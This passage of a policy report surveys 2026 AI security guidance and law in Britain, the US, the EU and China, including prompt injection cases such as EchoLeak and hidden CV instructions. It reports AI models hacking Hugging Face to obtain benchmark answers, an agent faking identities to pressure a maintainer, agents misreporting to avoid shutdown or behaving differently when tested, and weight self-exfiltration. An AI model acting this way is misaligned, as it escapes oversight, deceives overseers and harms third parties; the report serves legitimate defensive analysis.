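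The agencies introduce prompt injection before their five risk categories, rather than as one of them, and describe it as a risk that agents inherit from language models. Their example is a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They mention prompt injection again when discussing the many outside sources that can feed text to an agent, and under behaviour risks, alongside jailbreaks. They do not rank it against the other risks.

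It makes sense to call the risk inherited, because agents did not create the weakness. They add the ability to do damage with it, which depends largely on their privileges. But classifying the risk this way makes prompt injection hard to count. In the structural scenario, the malicious tool's instructions amount to an indirect prompt injection, though the agencies do not label them as one. The update agent that deletes the logs is a confused deputy, because it has permission to delete them and the employee does not. The agencies discuss confused deputies under privilege, yet they put this scenario under behaviour. An organisation that sorted its incidents into the five categories could therefore record similar attacks in three different places.

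The behaviour category also includes problems that involve no attacker. An agent told to maximise a server's running time might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. Agents may also behave differently when they detect a test, or misreport what they have done to avoid being shut down. Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage whether the cause is an attacker's email or the agent's misreading of its task. That may be why the agencies saw little need to separate attacks from malfunctions, but an investigator still has to find out which happened.

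The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. This is stricter than David C's advice, which lets each organisation decide how much risk it can tolerate. It is also stricter than current practice, since the agencies note in the same document that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The NCSC's summary for British readers repeats the advice to start small, according to New Business.

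Many of the detailed recommendations put limits outside the model. System designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, because an attacker who hijacked the agent could otherwise get it to skip the approval. A central service should check an agent's authority for every request, which would prevent the outdated approvals in the customer support scenario. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and a person should review any request to delete logs.

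Other recommendations rely on a model to recognise an attack. The agencies suggest prompt injection filters, a clear ranking of instructions in the prompt, and a second agent to check new tasks against policy. They acknowledge that input controls are only a partial remedy. Unlike David C, they do not prioritise deterministic limits over these measures. A company could adopt the filter and the second agent first because they are easier to install, and still have an agent with far too much access.

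The guidance does not discuss the theft of model weights. It treats AI security as part of ordinary cyber security because AI systems run on the same hardware, software and networks as other systems. This is sound advice for organising a security team, but experience with ordinary cyber security leads website specialists to expect a complete fix for prompt injection.

### Advice after the incidents of 2026

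The allied agencies issued further advice in July and August 2026, after AI models had acted without authorisation during tests. In one case, OpenAI told several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, to complete a benchmark of hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software hosted by OpenAI, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get the benchmark's answers.

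On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded with advice for organisations that use agents. It listed prompt injection among the risks, alongside deceptive behaviour and failures that spread between systems, and recommended minimal permissions, isolation and human approval for important actions. In OpenAI's test, the models targeted Hugging Face in pursuit of the goal they had been given, without any prompt injection. The agency still recommended much the same measures that protect an agent from malicious instructions in an email.

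Britain's AI Security Institute then described unauthorised behaviour in its own cyber tests. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute had intentionally given the agent internet access, so this was not an escape. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

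Earlier in August, the NCSC had suggested restricting agents' tools and data and ensuring that people could intervene, as Allison reported in the UK Defence Journal. On 20 August, the NCSC published interim advice, which it plans to replace with formal guidance. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*, the advice is for people who design and run systems for agents, in public bodies and in companies of any size.

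*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the centre wants organisations to begin by asking how much autonomy a task needs, and not to rely only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. Riskier agents should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks network connections by default and allows only those the task requires. The centre warns that an agent may find a flaw in the sandbox, as OpenAI's models did in the software around them. Someone should also be able to halt an agent at once, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model.

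Each agent should have its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials. The centre counts every key and logged-in session an agent can reach as part of its "blast radius", meaning what an attack or malfunction could damage. The credential behind Cline's unauthorised release still worked eight days after the company tried to delete it, whereas one that expired after a few hours would not have.

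A list of permitted connections gives limited protection, since EchoLeak could send data out through a permitted Microsoft service. The NCSC's other suggestion, a proxy that understands the services it connects to, could protect better if it checked what the agent asked each service to do.

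## United States law and presidential policy

The guidance from Britain and its allies is advisory, but Congress has addressed prompt injection in law, through a set of orders to the US military. The orders are part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, which took effect on 18 December 2025. Three White House documents on AI and cybersecurity followed in 2026. They apply to more of the government, but the only attack on AI they name is distillation.

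### The seven threats in section 1512

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress orders the secretary of defence to write a security policy for all the AI the department uses. The policy must address "security threats specific to" AI and machine learning, and the law names seven. The list does not define them, but all seven terms have common meanings.

| Entry in the law | What happens | Example |
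|---|---|---|
| Model serialization attacks | An attacker hides a program in a model file, and it runs when someone loads the file | An engineer downloads a booby-trapped model |
| Model tampering | An attacker changes the model so that it misbehaves | A hidden trigger makes the model give wrong answers |
| Data leakage | The system reveals private data | EchoLeak |
| Adversarial prompt injection | The model treats an attacker's text as an instruction | A job applicant hides an order in a CV |
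| Model extraction | An attacker recovers a model's parameters or abilities from its answers | Carlini and colleagues recover a model's final layer |
| Model jailbreaks | A user gets the model to do what it should refuse | Testers obtain hacking tips from ChatGPT |
| Supply chain attacks | An attacker compromises something that the system's builders or users rely on | Someone publishes an unauthorised version of Cline |

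Serialization means converting a model into a file. Some older file formats can store commands for rebuilding the model alongside its weights, and the computer runs those commands when it loads the file. Newer formats store only numbers and labels, so a department could block this attack by accepting only those formats. It has no comparable rule for prompt injection.

Choosing a safer model format does less to rule out tampering. *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement* (Bluhm, 2026) describes ShadowLogic, a technique that the security company HiddenLayer developed to demonstrate the problem. It hides malicious behaviour in a model's computational graph, the set of operations the model performs. The behaviour can stay dormant until a particular input triggers it, and it can survive conversion to another format.

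The seven entries overlap because some describe methods and others describe results. EchoLeak, for example, was both a prompt injection and a data leak, so a department that filed each case under one heading would undercount either prompt injections or data leaks.

Like NIST's classification, the law's list omits theft of model weights through an ordinary break-in, though the word "including" lets the department add it. It is also unclear whether the list covers distillation, which is commonly called model extraction but falls outside NIST's definition of the term. The law requires the department to adopt "industry-recognized frameworks" without naming one, so the choice of framework could decide whether the policy covers distillation.

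Official summaries describe the list of threats imprecisely. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* calls the threats "unique" to AI, although data leakage and supply chain attacks also affect ordinary software. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) summary, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), gives counterfeit parts, data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access as examples of what the policy must address, but the first two are in section 1513 instead. The CRS summary mentions neither prompt injection nor model extraction.

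### Whom section 1512 binds, and what became of it

The section binds the secretary of defence but places no requirements on AI companies, civilian agencies or the department's contractors. A hospital that buys the same email assistant as the Pentagon therefore gets no direct benefit. The policy would apply to contractors only if the department wrote it into their contracts.

The policy must cover an AI system's whole life cycle and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. It must also include training to help staff recognise weaknesses specific to AI. It was due on 16 June 2026, 180 days after the act became law.

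Congress asked for a report to the armed services committees by 31 August. The report was to assess current practices and gaps, including the risks of AI software that staff use without permission and of models from "foreign countries of concern". Congress also asked whether commercial products that monitor AI systems while they run could help the department.

In August, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still three weeks away. The department does not appear to have published either document by early December. The law does not require publication, so the department may have finished both and given the report only to Congress.

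### What contractors must protect

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for AI that the Department of Defense acquires. It also requires the secretary to change procurement rules so that companies with a contract to develop, deploy, store or host such AI must follow the framework. The Institute for Law & AI lists the section among the act's notable AI provisions.

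Section 1513 covers theft of model weights. The framework must address the "unintended exposure or theft" of AI systems and data, and the definition of a system includes its weights, source code, training data and training methods. The framework must also address insiders, poisoned training data and "adversarial tampering". The section does not name prompt injection. Injection does not alter the model, so whether it counts as tampering is debatable. But the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security, which is broad enough to include it.

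Protection has to be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers used for intelligence, military command and weapons. Congress did not specify measures like those in RAND's five levels. It also told the secretary to weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI development, which gives a contractor grounds to argue against expensive requirements.

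The framework covers only AI that the department acquires. A developer's newest internal model may interest foreign spies most, but the framework doesn't cover it until the department acquires it. When a company sells the same model to the military and the public, better protection for the weights could benefit both. But the company might keep a separate copy for the military and apply the stricter rules only to that copy.

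Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress update to Congress, which was also due on 16 June. The secretary should build on existing programmes where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks whether defence contractors meet security standards. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended that programme's second phase, due to start on 10 November, and began a review to reduce the programme's burden on companies, the Washington Examiner reported. Section 1513 still applies, but the suspension removes an obvious way to enforce the new requirements soon.

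In October, Vincent (2026) reported on a bipartisan Senate bill that would push the Department of Defense to expand its oversight and would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

### NSA guidance against foreign governments

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop guidance on protecting AI from "theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries". The director must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, the parts of the supply chain that would help a rival government most, and ways to detect an attack and recover from it.

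The guidance matches the threat to model weights more closely than section 1512 does. It also covers sabotage, which could include prompt injection by a foreign intelligence service. Prompt injection by a criminal would be outside the guidance's main purpose, though the defences would be much the same.

Companies do not have to follow the guidance, and Congress set no deadline for it in section 6601. The director may publish it at a classified level and choose which companies and researchers receive it, so a small AI company might never see the most useful parts.

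### The proposed incident reporting programme

None of these sections creates a central record of attacks on the military's AI. A House subcommittee proposed one in May 2026, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The proposal would require the department to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities promptly to one official, who would sort them by whether they needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For a department-wide problem, the official would require a corrective plan and check any fixes before the system could stay in use.

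The proposal defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside approved limits or seriously degrades a mission, and it includes near misses. A vulnerability is an exploitable weakness or "systemic issue" that could lead to unauthorised behaviour, among other things. If a flaw like EchoLeak had been in the military's own assistant, staff would have had to report it even if no attacker had used it, which rules that cover only incidents would not require.

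The proposal is poorly suited to weight theft. If someone copies a model from a server, the AI system has caused no harm, stayed within its limits and kept working normally. The definition of a vulnerability mentions mission performance, system integrity, safety and behaviour, but not confidentiality. Staff might therefore have to report an agent that sent the wrong email but not the theft of an entire model. They would report the theft, if at all, under ordinary cybersecurity rules.

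The programme would protect service members, civilian staff and contractors from retaliation for good-faith reports. The secretary would also send Congress annual reports from 2027 to 2031, each with an unclassified part. Those parts could provide the first regular public counts of such problems in the US military.

The same subcommittee text would speed up AI adoption, with the goal of putting new models on the department's platforms within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for thorough security testing. That deployment framework would have to work alongside the section 1512 policy and the section 1513 framework.

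The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, and negotiators released a compromise text on 8 December, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). The bill was not law on that date, so the proposed reporting duty was not in force. The compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a pilot of automated tools for managing data security in AI systems. Such tools typically look for sensitive data and show who can access it, which could reduce what a hijacked assistant can leak.

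### Three presidential texts

The White House addressed AI security in a strategy, an executive order and a national security memorandum, all within three months. These documents differ widely in how much they cover AI as a target of attack.

| Text | Protecting AI | Using or resisting AI as a tool | Attack on AI named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Strategy, March 2026 | Secure data, infrastructure and models | Use AI agents to defend and disrupt networks | None |
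| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Protect intellectual property and any models developers share with the government | Find software flaws, measure models' hacking ability, prosecute people who use AI to break in | None |
| NSPM-11, 5 June | Protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems | Adopt AI for military and intelligence work | Malicious distillation |

The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) has six broad goals, and most of its material on AI is under the fifth, keeping the country's lead in technology. The strategy promises to secure the "AI technology stack", including data centres, and the models behind American leadership in AI, but gives no measures for doing so. The National Cyber Director had promised an accompanying action plan, but none appeared with the strategy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The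 Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026).

The strategy also promises to "rapidly adopt and promote" AI agents for network defence, in secure ways. These agents would themselves be targets. An Army official raised this problem in August while discussing Project Griffin, which aims to build agents that respond to intrusions automatically. The official said that if adversaries attack vulnerable agents, "now we're exposed", according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026).

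Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is mostly about AI as a tool. It orders agencies to strengthen federal computers and to measure how well advanced models can hack. The NSA's director can designate a model a "covered frontier model" if its hacking abilities pass a threshold. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The designation does not depend on a model's resistance to prompt injection, so an easily hijacked model with modest hacking skills would fall below the threshold.

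The order treats AI as a target in two places. Its stated policy includes protecting American intellectual property from theft, and it requires security measures, including protections against insiders, for models that developers share with the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

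The order also creates a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can work together to find software flaws and distribute patches. This is more useful against ordinary flaws, such as the failure of Copilot's filter to catch some links, than against prompt injection, which no patch can fully fix.

Developers' participation in the review of new models is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing system. The Congressional Research Service notes that the scheme could miss important models if developers decline to participate. It also notes that the administration has taken stronger action elsewhere, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. That measure also addressed misuse of the model rather than attacks on it, such as prompt injection or theft.

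### Does NSPM-11 cover prompt injection?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) governs AI in the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems "from design through deployment". It directs four officials, including the director of the NSA, to develop partnerships with AI companies to protect advanced technology, "including from malicious distillation attacks". Those partnerships can include sharing intelligence, running joint attack exercises and helping companies vet employees.

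HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, published Bluhm's article on the memorandum two weeks later. Bluhm acknowledges that distillation is the attack the memorandum specifically names. But when discussing the definition of AI security, Bluhm goes straight on to describe prompt injection, extraction, poisoned data and hidden triggers as risks that organisations must be ready to handle, so a reader could easily conclude that the White House had listed them all.

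Prompt injection is within the memorandum's scope because it violates properties that the definition covers, usually integrity or confidentiality. The memorandum also defines incident response to include data loss and "adversarial attacks", which would cover a case like EchoLeak in an intelligence agency. However, the memorandum does not require any particular defence against prompt injection, such as limits on what an agent can do after reading untrusted text.

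Specific requirements could come from the baseline security practices that the memorandum orders agencies to write. The definition would allow those practices either to require deterministic limits on AI agents or to recommend a filter that adaptive attackers can beat.

Bluhm also argues that the memorandum favours security tools that work independently of any one model supplier. Agencies need a way to check models from different companies, and the memorandum encourages them to use several suppliers. But it does not require outside products, and an agency could develop its own tests. HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in Bluhm's reading.

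The memorandum creates no rights that a company or citizen could enforce in court. Its effect on suppliers will come mainly through contracts. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), a law firm alert, predicts that agencies will turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements. Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

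### Suppliers who can change or disable a system

Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure, through contract terms or other means, that "no commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This policy covers the system's supplier as well as outside attackers.

Section 1512 does not list deliberate interference by a supplier as a threat. Tampering and supply chain attacks usually involve an outsider who compromises a supplier, whereas here the supplier itself might act openly and within its normal powers. An AI company can suspend an account, add a filter or replace a model with a newer version. Microsoft used this kind of control to repair EchoLeak for everyone, and a supplier could use the same control to stop a military system during a conflict.

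A contract can forbid a supplier from using this power, but the supplier would still have it as long as the model ran on the supplier's computers. To remove it, the government would have to run the model on equipment it controlled. That would usually require a copy of the weights, and each additional copy would give spies another opportunity to steal them. The government's copies would also need their own security updates, which might arrive later than those for the supplier's other customers.

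Taken literally, the policy also calls for more protection against prompt injection than anyone can guarantee, because an adversary who sends an email that stops an assistant from working has degraded the system. Like the ETSI requirement to withstand attacks, the policy is more workable if it applies to the whole system rather than to the model.

### The October deadlines

Many of the memorandum's tasks were due within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. They included the partnerships with companies, the baseline security practices, standard methods for testing AI and a training curriculum for national security staff.

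Agencies could have met these deadlines without publishing anything by then, because they have to send the baseline practices to four White House officials for review before publication, and some testing methods may be classified. In September, within the 120 days, the NSA and two other agencies published a joint advisory on distillation, the attack that the memorandum names. But the advisory is addressed to companies generally, while the memorandum calls for partnerships with willing ones.

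Training seems to be at an early stage. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported on 7 December that the department was creating some "very basic" but required AI courses, citing Rebecca Morgan, who directs the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's academy. These courses may not be the curriculum that the memorandum ordered, which has to cover the limitations of the most advanced AI. But if staff are only now getting basic courses, many are probably using AI without having learned that an email can hijack an assistant.

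### Is hijacking someone's agent a computer crime?

Executive Order 14409 also directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. It cites three existing laws, on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and creates no new offence. The order refers to people who employ "AI agents to unlawfully access data", which most naturally describes criminals using their own agents. The wording can also cover someone who hijacks a victim's agent, because that person uses AI to get the data too. Whether the hijacking is a crime depends on the three cited laws.

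The most relevant law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it an offence to knowingly send a program, information, code or command and so intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. The Act defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. This offence fits well when a prompt injection destroys data. If an attacker emails an instruction that makes an assistant delete its user's files, the attacker has sent information and intentionally destroyed data, and a prosecutor need not prove that the attacker ever logged in.

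An attack like EchoLeak is harder to prosecute as damage because it would only copy data, and the definition of damage leaves out confidentiality. A prosecutor would probably charge the attacker instead with intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The defence could argue that the attacker only sent an email to an address that accepts messages from anyone, and that the assistant, which had permission to read the files, copied the data.

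The prosecution has the better argument. The attacker had no right to the files and deliberately caused a program to fetch them. SQL injection also works by sending text to a computer that accepts input from the public, and US prosecutors treated it as hacking in their 2009 case against Albert Gonzalez over attacks on the payment company Heartland and several retailers. If using a confused deputy were a defence, an attacker could avoid the law by getting someone else's software to read the files. Still, Congress did not write the Act with language models in mind, and a court would have to decide whether prompting a program to fetch files counts as accessing a computer.

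The Supreme Court's *Van Buren* decision protects people who misuse information they are entitled to access, so it is little help to an outsider. It could protect an employee who injects instructions into a company assistant to retrieve a file they are already allowed to open, but it would not protect one who used the assistant to reach a colleague's private mailbox.

Wire fraud may be a better charge when the attacker wants money. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a false notice in a bill led an agent to pay the attacker. Criminals have long sent false invoices to people, and the company loses money whether a person or an agent pays. A court might still have to consider whether deceiving software counts as deceiving its owner.

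A broad reading of the damage offence could also cover the website owners who hide text telling AI crawlers to return random numbers, though few would call them criminals. An owner could argue that the crawler came uninvited and that the text was on their own page. The main issues would be intent and authorisation, as they would be for Alibaba Cloud's hidden instructions to a customer's agent.

### The gaps according to the GAO

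The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, examined the subject in *AI and Cybersecurity*, published on 20 November 2026. Most of the report's main findings are about AI as a tool, as are both attacks in its summary. In one, criminals used AI agents to test malware against security products. In the other, an unskilled attacker used commercial AI services to exploit weak passwords.

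GAO also found that generative AI creates new risks for the defenders who use it and can "expand the attack surface", meaning the points where an attacker might get in. The experts it consulted identified inconsistent regulation, too little data sharing and problems with the technology's underlying design. GAO reported that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI attacks or defends computers. Without them, an agency cannot easily compare two defensive products, and each vendor can choose a test that favors its own product.

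Jennifer Franks, GAO's director of information technology and cybersecurity, advised agencies in a webinar to consider a model together with its data, prompts, interfaces and "downstream" actions, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. An agency following this advice would ask what an assistant could do after reading a hostile email, as well as whether the model would recognise the email as hostile.

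GAO offers 16 policy options rather than formal recommendations. Several would limit the damage from prompt injection even though GAO's summary does not present them that way:

- Require a person to authorise important actions that an AI system starts.
- Keep a rule-based or manual alternative for critical security functions in case the AI fails.
- Restrict unpredictable, autonomous AI in important functions until someone certifies it.
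- Support research on managing the identities of AI agents.

The first three put limits outside the model, as David C and the Five Eyes agencies advise. Human approval would work only if the approver had time to check the action itself rather than the agent's summary of it. Certification would need the test criteria that GAO found missing.

GAO designed these options for AI used in cybersecurity, where agents may be able to block traffic or shut down machines. An assistant that searches email and writes reports is outside that focus, even though EchoLeak affected this kind of product.

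## The European Union and China

The European Union and China regulate private companies directly, whereas most American law on attacks against AI binds government departments. As of December 2026, however, the binding rules that would cover a hijacked AI office assistant in the EU or China are mainly general rules on software flaws and personal data. The EU has postponed its security rules for high-risk AI systems, and China's broadest official list of attacks on AI is non-binding guidance.

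### The attacks listed in Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The CV-screening system in David C's example would count as high-risk, while a general office assistant like Copilot usually would not.

The Act's security rules for high-risk systems are in the fifth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15*, which first sets a general requirement that the systems resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV fits this description, because the applicant may submit a CV but has no authority to change how the system scores it. A jailbreak fits less well, since the attacker is usually an authorised user. Model theft does not fit, because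 copying a model does not change how it works.

The paragraph then lists attacks that developers must take measures against "where appropriate".

| Entry in Article 15 | Prompt injection | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (manipulated training data) | No | No |
| Model poisoning (manipulated pre-trained components) | No | No |
| Inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake" | Probably | No |
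| Confidentiality attacks | If it leaks data | Probably |
| Model flaws | Arguably | Doubtful |

The entry on mistakes is the closest to prompt injection, though the Act's labels for it, "adversarial examples or model evasion", come from research on models that classify things. In a typical adversarial example, a few stickers on a stop sign make a model identify it as a different sign. A model that follows a hidden instruction has also done something its developer did not want because of an input written for that purpose. A developer could still argue that the model made no mistake, since it did not misread anything. But the general requirement covers any altered output, which supports reading the entry to include prompt injection.

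The article does not define "confidentiality attacks". Carlini and colleagues' recovery of a model's final layer would fit the term's ordinary meaning, because the owner kept that layer's weights secret. Distillation fits less well, since the distiller trains on answers that the owner sells. A break-in that ends with stolen weights clearly breaches confidentiality, but the list concerns "AI specific vulnerabilities", which do not include stolen passwords.

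"Model flaws" could cover almost anything, including the lack of a boundary between instructions and data. The Commission's plain-language summary of the article, which has no legal force, omits this entry, so a developer who relied on the summary could miss the entry that best describes that weakness.

Article 15 also calls for systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but requires them to be "resilient" to attacks, without that qualification. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly separates adversarial causes of unexpected output from non-adversarial ones, such as data that differ from what the model was trained on. Taken literally, Article 15's stricter wording for attacks applies to a problem that David C doubts anyone can fully solve. The article's next sentence makes the requirement more realistic by calling for technical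 solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, which could include limits outside the model.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, gave businesses more time to meet the high-risk requirements, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives separate compliance dates for stand-alone systems and for AI built into other products. The amendment did not postpone the duties of companies that develop the largest models.

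| Duty | Who has it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security of stand-alone high-risk systems (AI Act, Article 15) | Developers | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Security of high-risk AI built into products (AI Act, Article 15) | Developers | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Security and incident reporting for the largest models (AI Act, Article 55) | Developers | Applies; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
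| Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturers | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
| Security requirements for digital products (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturers | Applies from 11 December 2027 |

A company can therefore put a CV-screening system on the market today without showing that the system resists hidden instructions, at least under the AI Act.

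### Article 55 and the code of practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced abilities and could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or order a recall until a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

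The details are in a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code and follow it to show that they comply with the Act, or show compliance in another way, with the same legal duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the safety and security chapter only. Meta and the Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of distillation are not on the list.

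The independent experts who led the work of drafting that chapter expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the computing threshold could soon include hundreds of models and urged the Commission to update it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats jailbreaks and model theft as separate problems. Jailbreaks come under "safety mitigations", which must hold up under "adversarial pressure" such as jailbreaking. Theft comes under "security mitigations", along with unauthorised access and unauthorised releases. Neither category covers prompt injection well. The document applies to models and not to the systems built on them, so an injection that leaks one company's mailbox matters under it only if it adds to a systemic risk.

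### Which thieves the code covers

Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its defences should stop, including outside attackers who do not work for a state. The code's glossary describes these attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop a similar attacker.

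The goal must also include insider threats. The definition covers senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get hired, AI models that copy their own weights out of storage, and accidental leaks. Anthropic has signed the code, but its ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so the company would need further protection, or a narrow reading of the definition, to meet this requirement.

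The code does not include state hackers on its compulsory list, but a signatory must consider "other expected threat actors" in light of what its models can do now and are likely to do later. The developer of a leading model would find it hard to argue that it does not expect foreign spies, but the code does not specify how capable a spy the company must be able to stop.

The code requires signatories to keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory. They must also check at least every six months who and what has access. The code also calls for background checks, tests of employees' integrity, and limits on the rate of output from interfaces that can reach the weights. Signatories can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim. They must also tell the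 AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, how far their security matches guidance such as RAND's.

The code's security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag behind the leading models by four months on average, so a leading model could lose the code's protection soon after release, while it is still in wide use. The exemption makes sense if the only concern is that thieves will gain dangerous abilities, because they could legally download a better model. But it does not protect the owner's commercial interest in the weights. Companies may also disagree about which model is more capable, since the lag varies with the benchmark.

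### Is the loss of weights a reportable incident?

The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The period starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The first report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

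The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of the weights or associated assets from secure storage by an unauthorised actor or by the model. An intruder who opens the file without copying anything has therefore still caused a reportable breach. Collecting a model's answers for distillation does not meet this definition, because the answers were never in secure storage. This would exclude the campaigns against Claude, regardless of how many exchanges they involved.

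The Act itself supports this duty less clearly. It defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A theft of weights alone may cause none of these except, arguably, harm to property. The code also provides that the Act's definitions prevail over its own. A signatory could therefore argue that it need not report a theft, but it would have to explain why the code sets a deadline for reporting one. The argument is stronger for a company that has not signed the code.

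### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not it uses AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Under the timetable in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix is available, while one on an incident is due within a month.

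The manufacturer files the report on a single online platform, which sends it to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the manufacturer has its main base in the EU, and usually also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That CSIRT passes it on to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The duty to report falls on manufacturers, not on companies that merely use a flawed assistant, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says "all entities" must report.

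A prompt injection flaw has to pass three tests before a manufacturer must report it.

Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers an AI assistant depends first on whether the assistant is a product. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a staff document that is not an official position, treats stand-alone cloud services as outside the law. It treats remote processing as covered if a product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for it. An assistant that people use only through a website may therefore fall outside the law, while the same assistant inside an installed email program could fall within it. Microsoft describes Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, but some customers use it inside installed office software, so its status could depend on how they access it.

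The second test is whether the flaw is a vulnerability, which the Act defines as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. NIST's glossary separates weaknesses from vulnerabilities, but the Act's definition includes both, and a language model's tendency to obey injected text easily counts as a "susceptibility". Applied too broadly, that reading would give every assistant one permanent vulnerability. A vulnerability report is more useful if it describes a specific attack path in a specific product, such as the links that Copilot's filter missed.

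The last test, which is the hardest to meet, requires the manufacturer to have "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. EchoLeak would fail it despite its critical severity score, because nobody is known to have used it to attack a customer. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares the EU's category with the "known exploited vulnerabilities" that the United States tracks, which also depend on what attackers have done.

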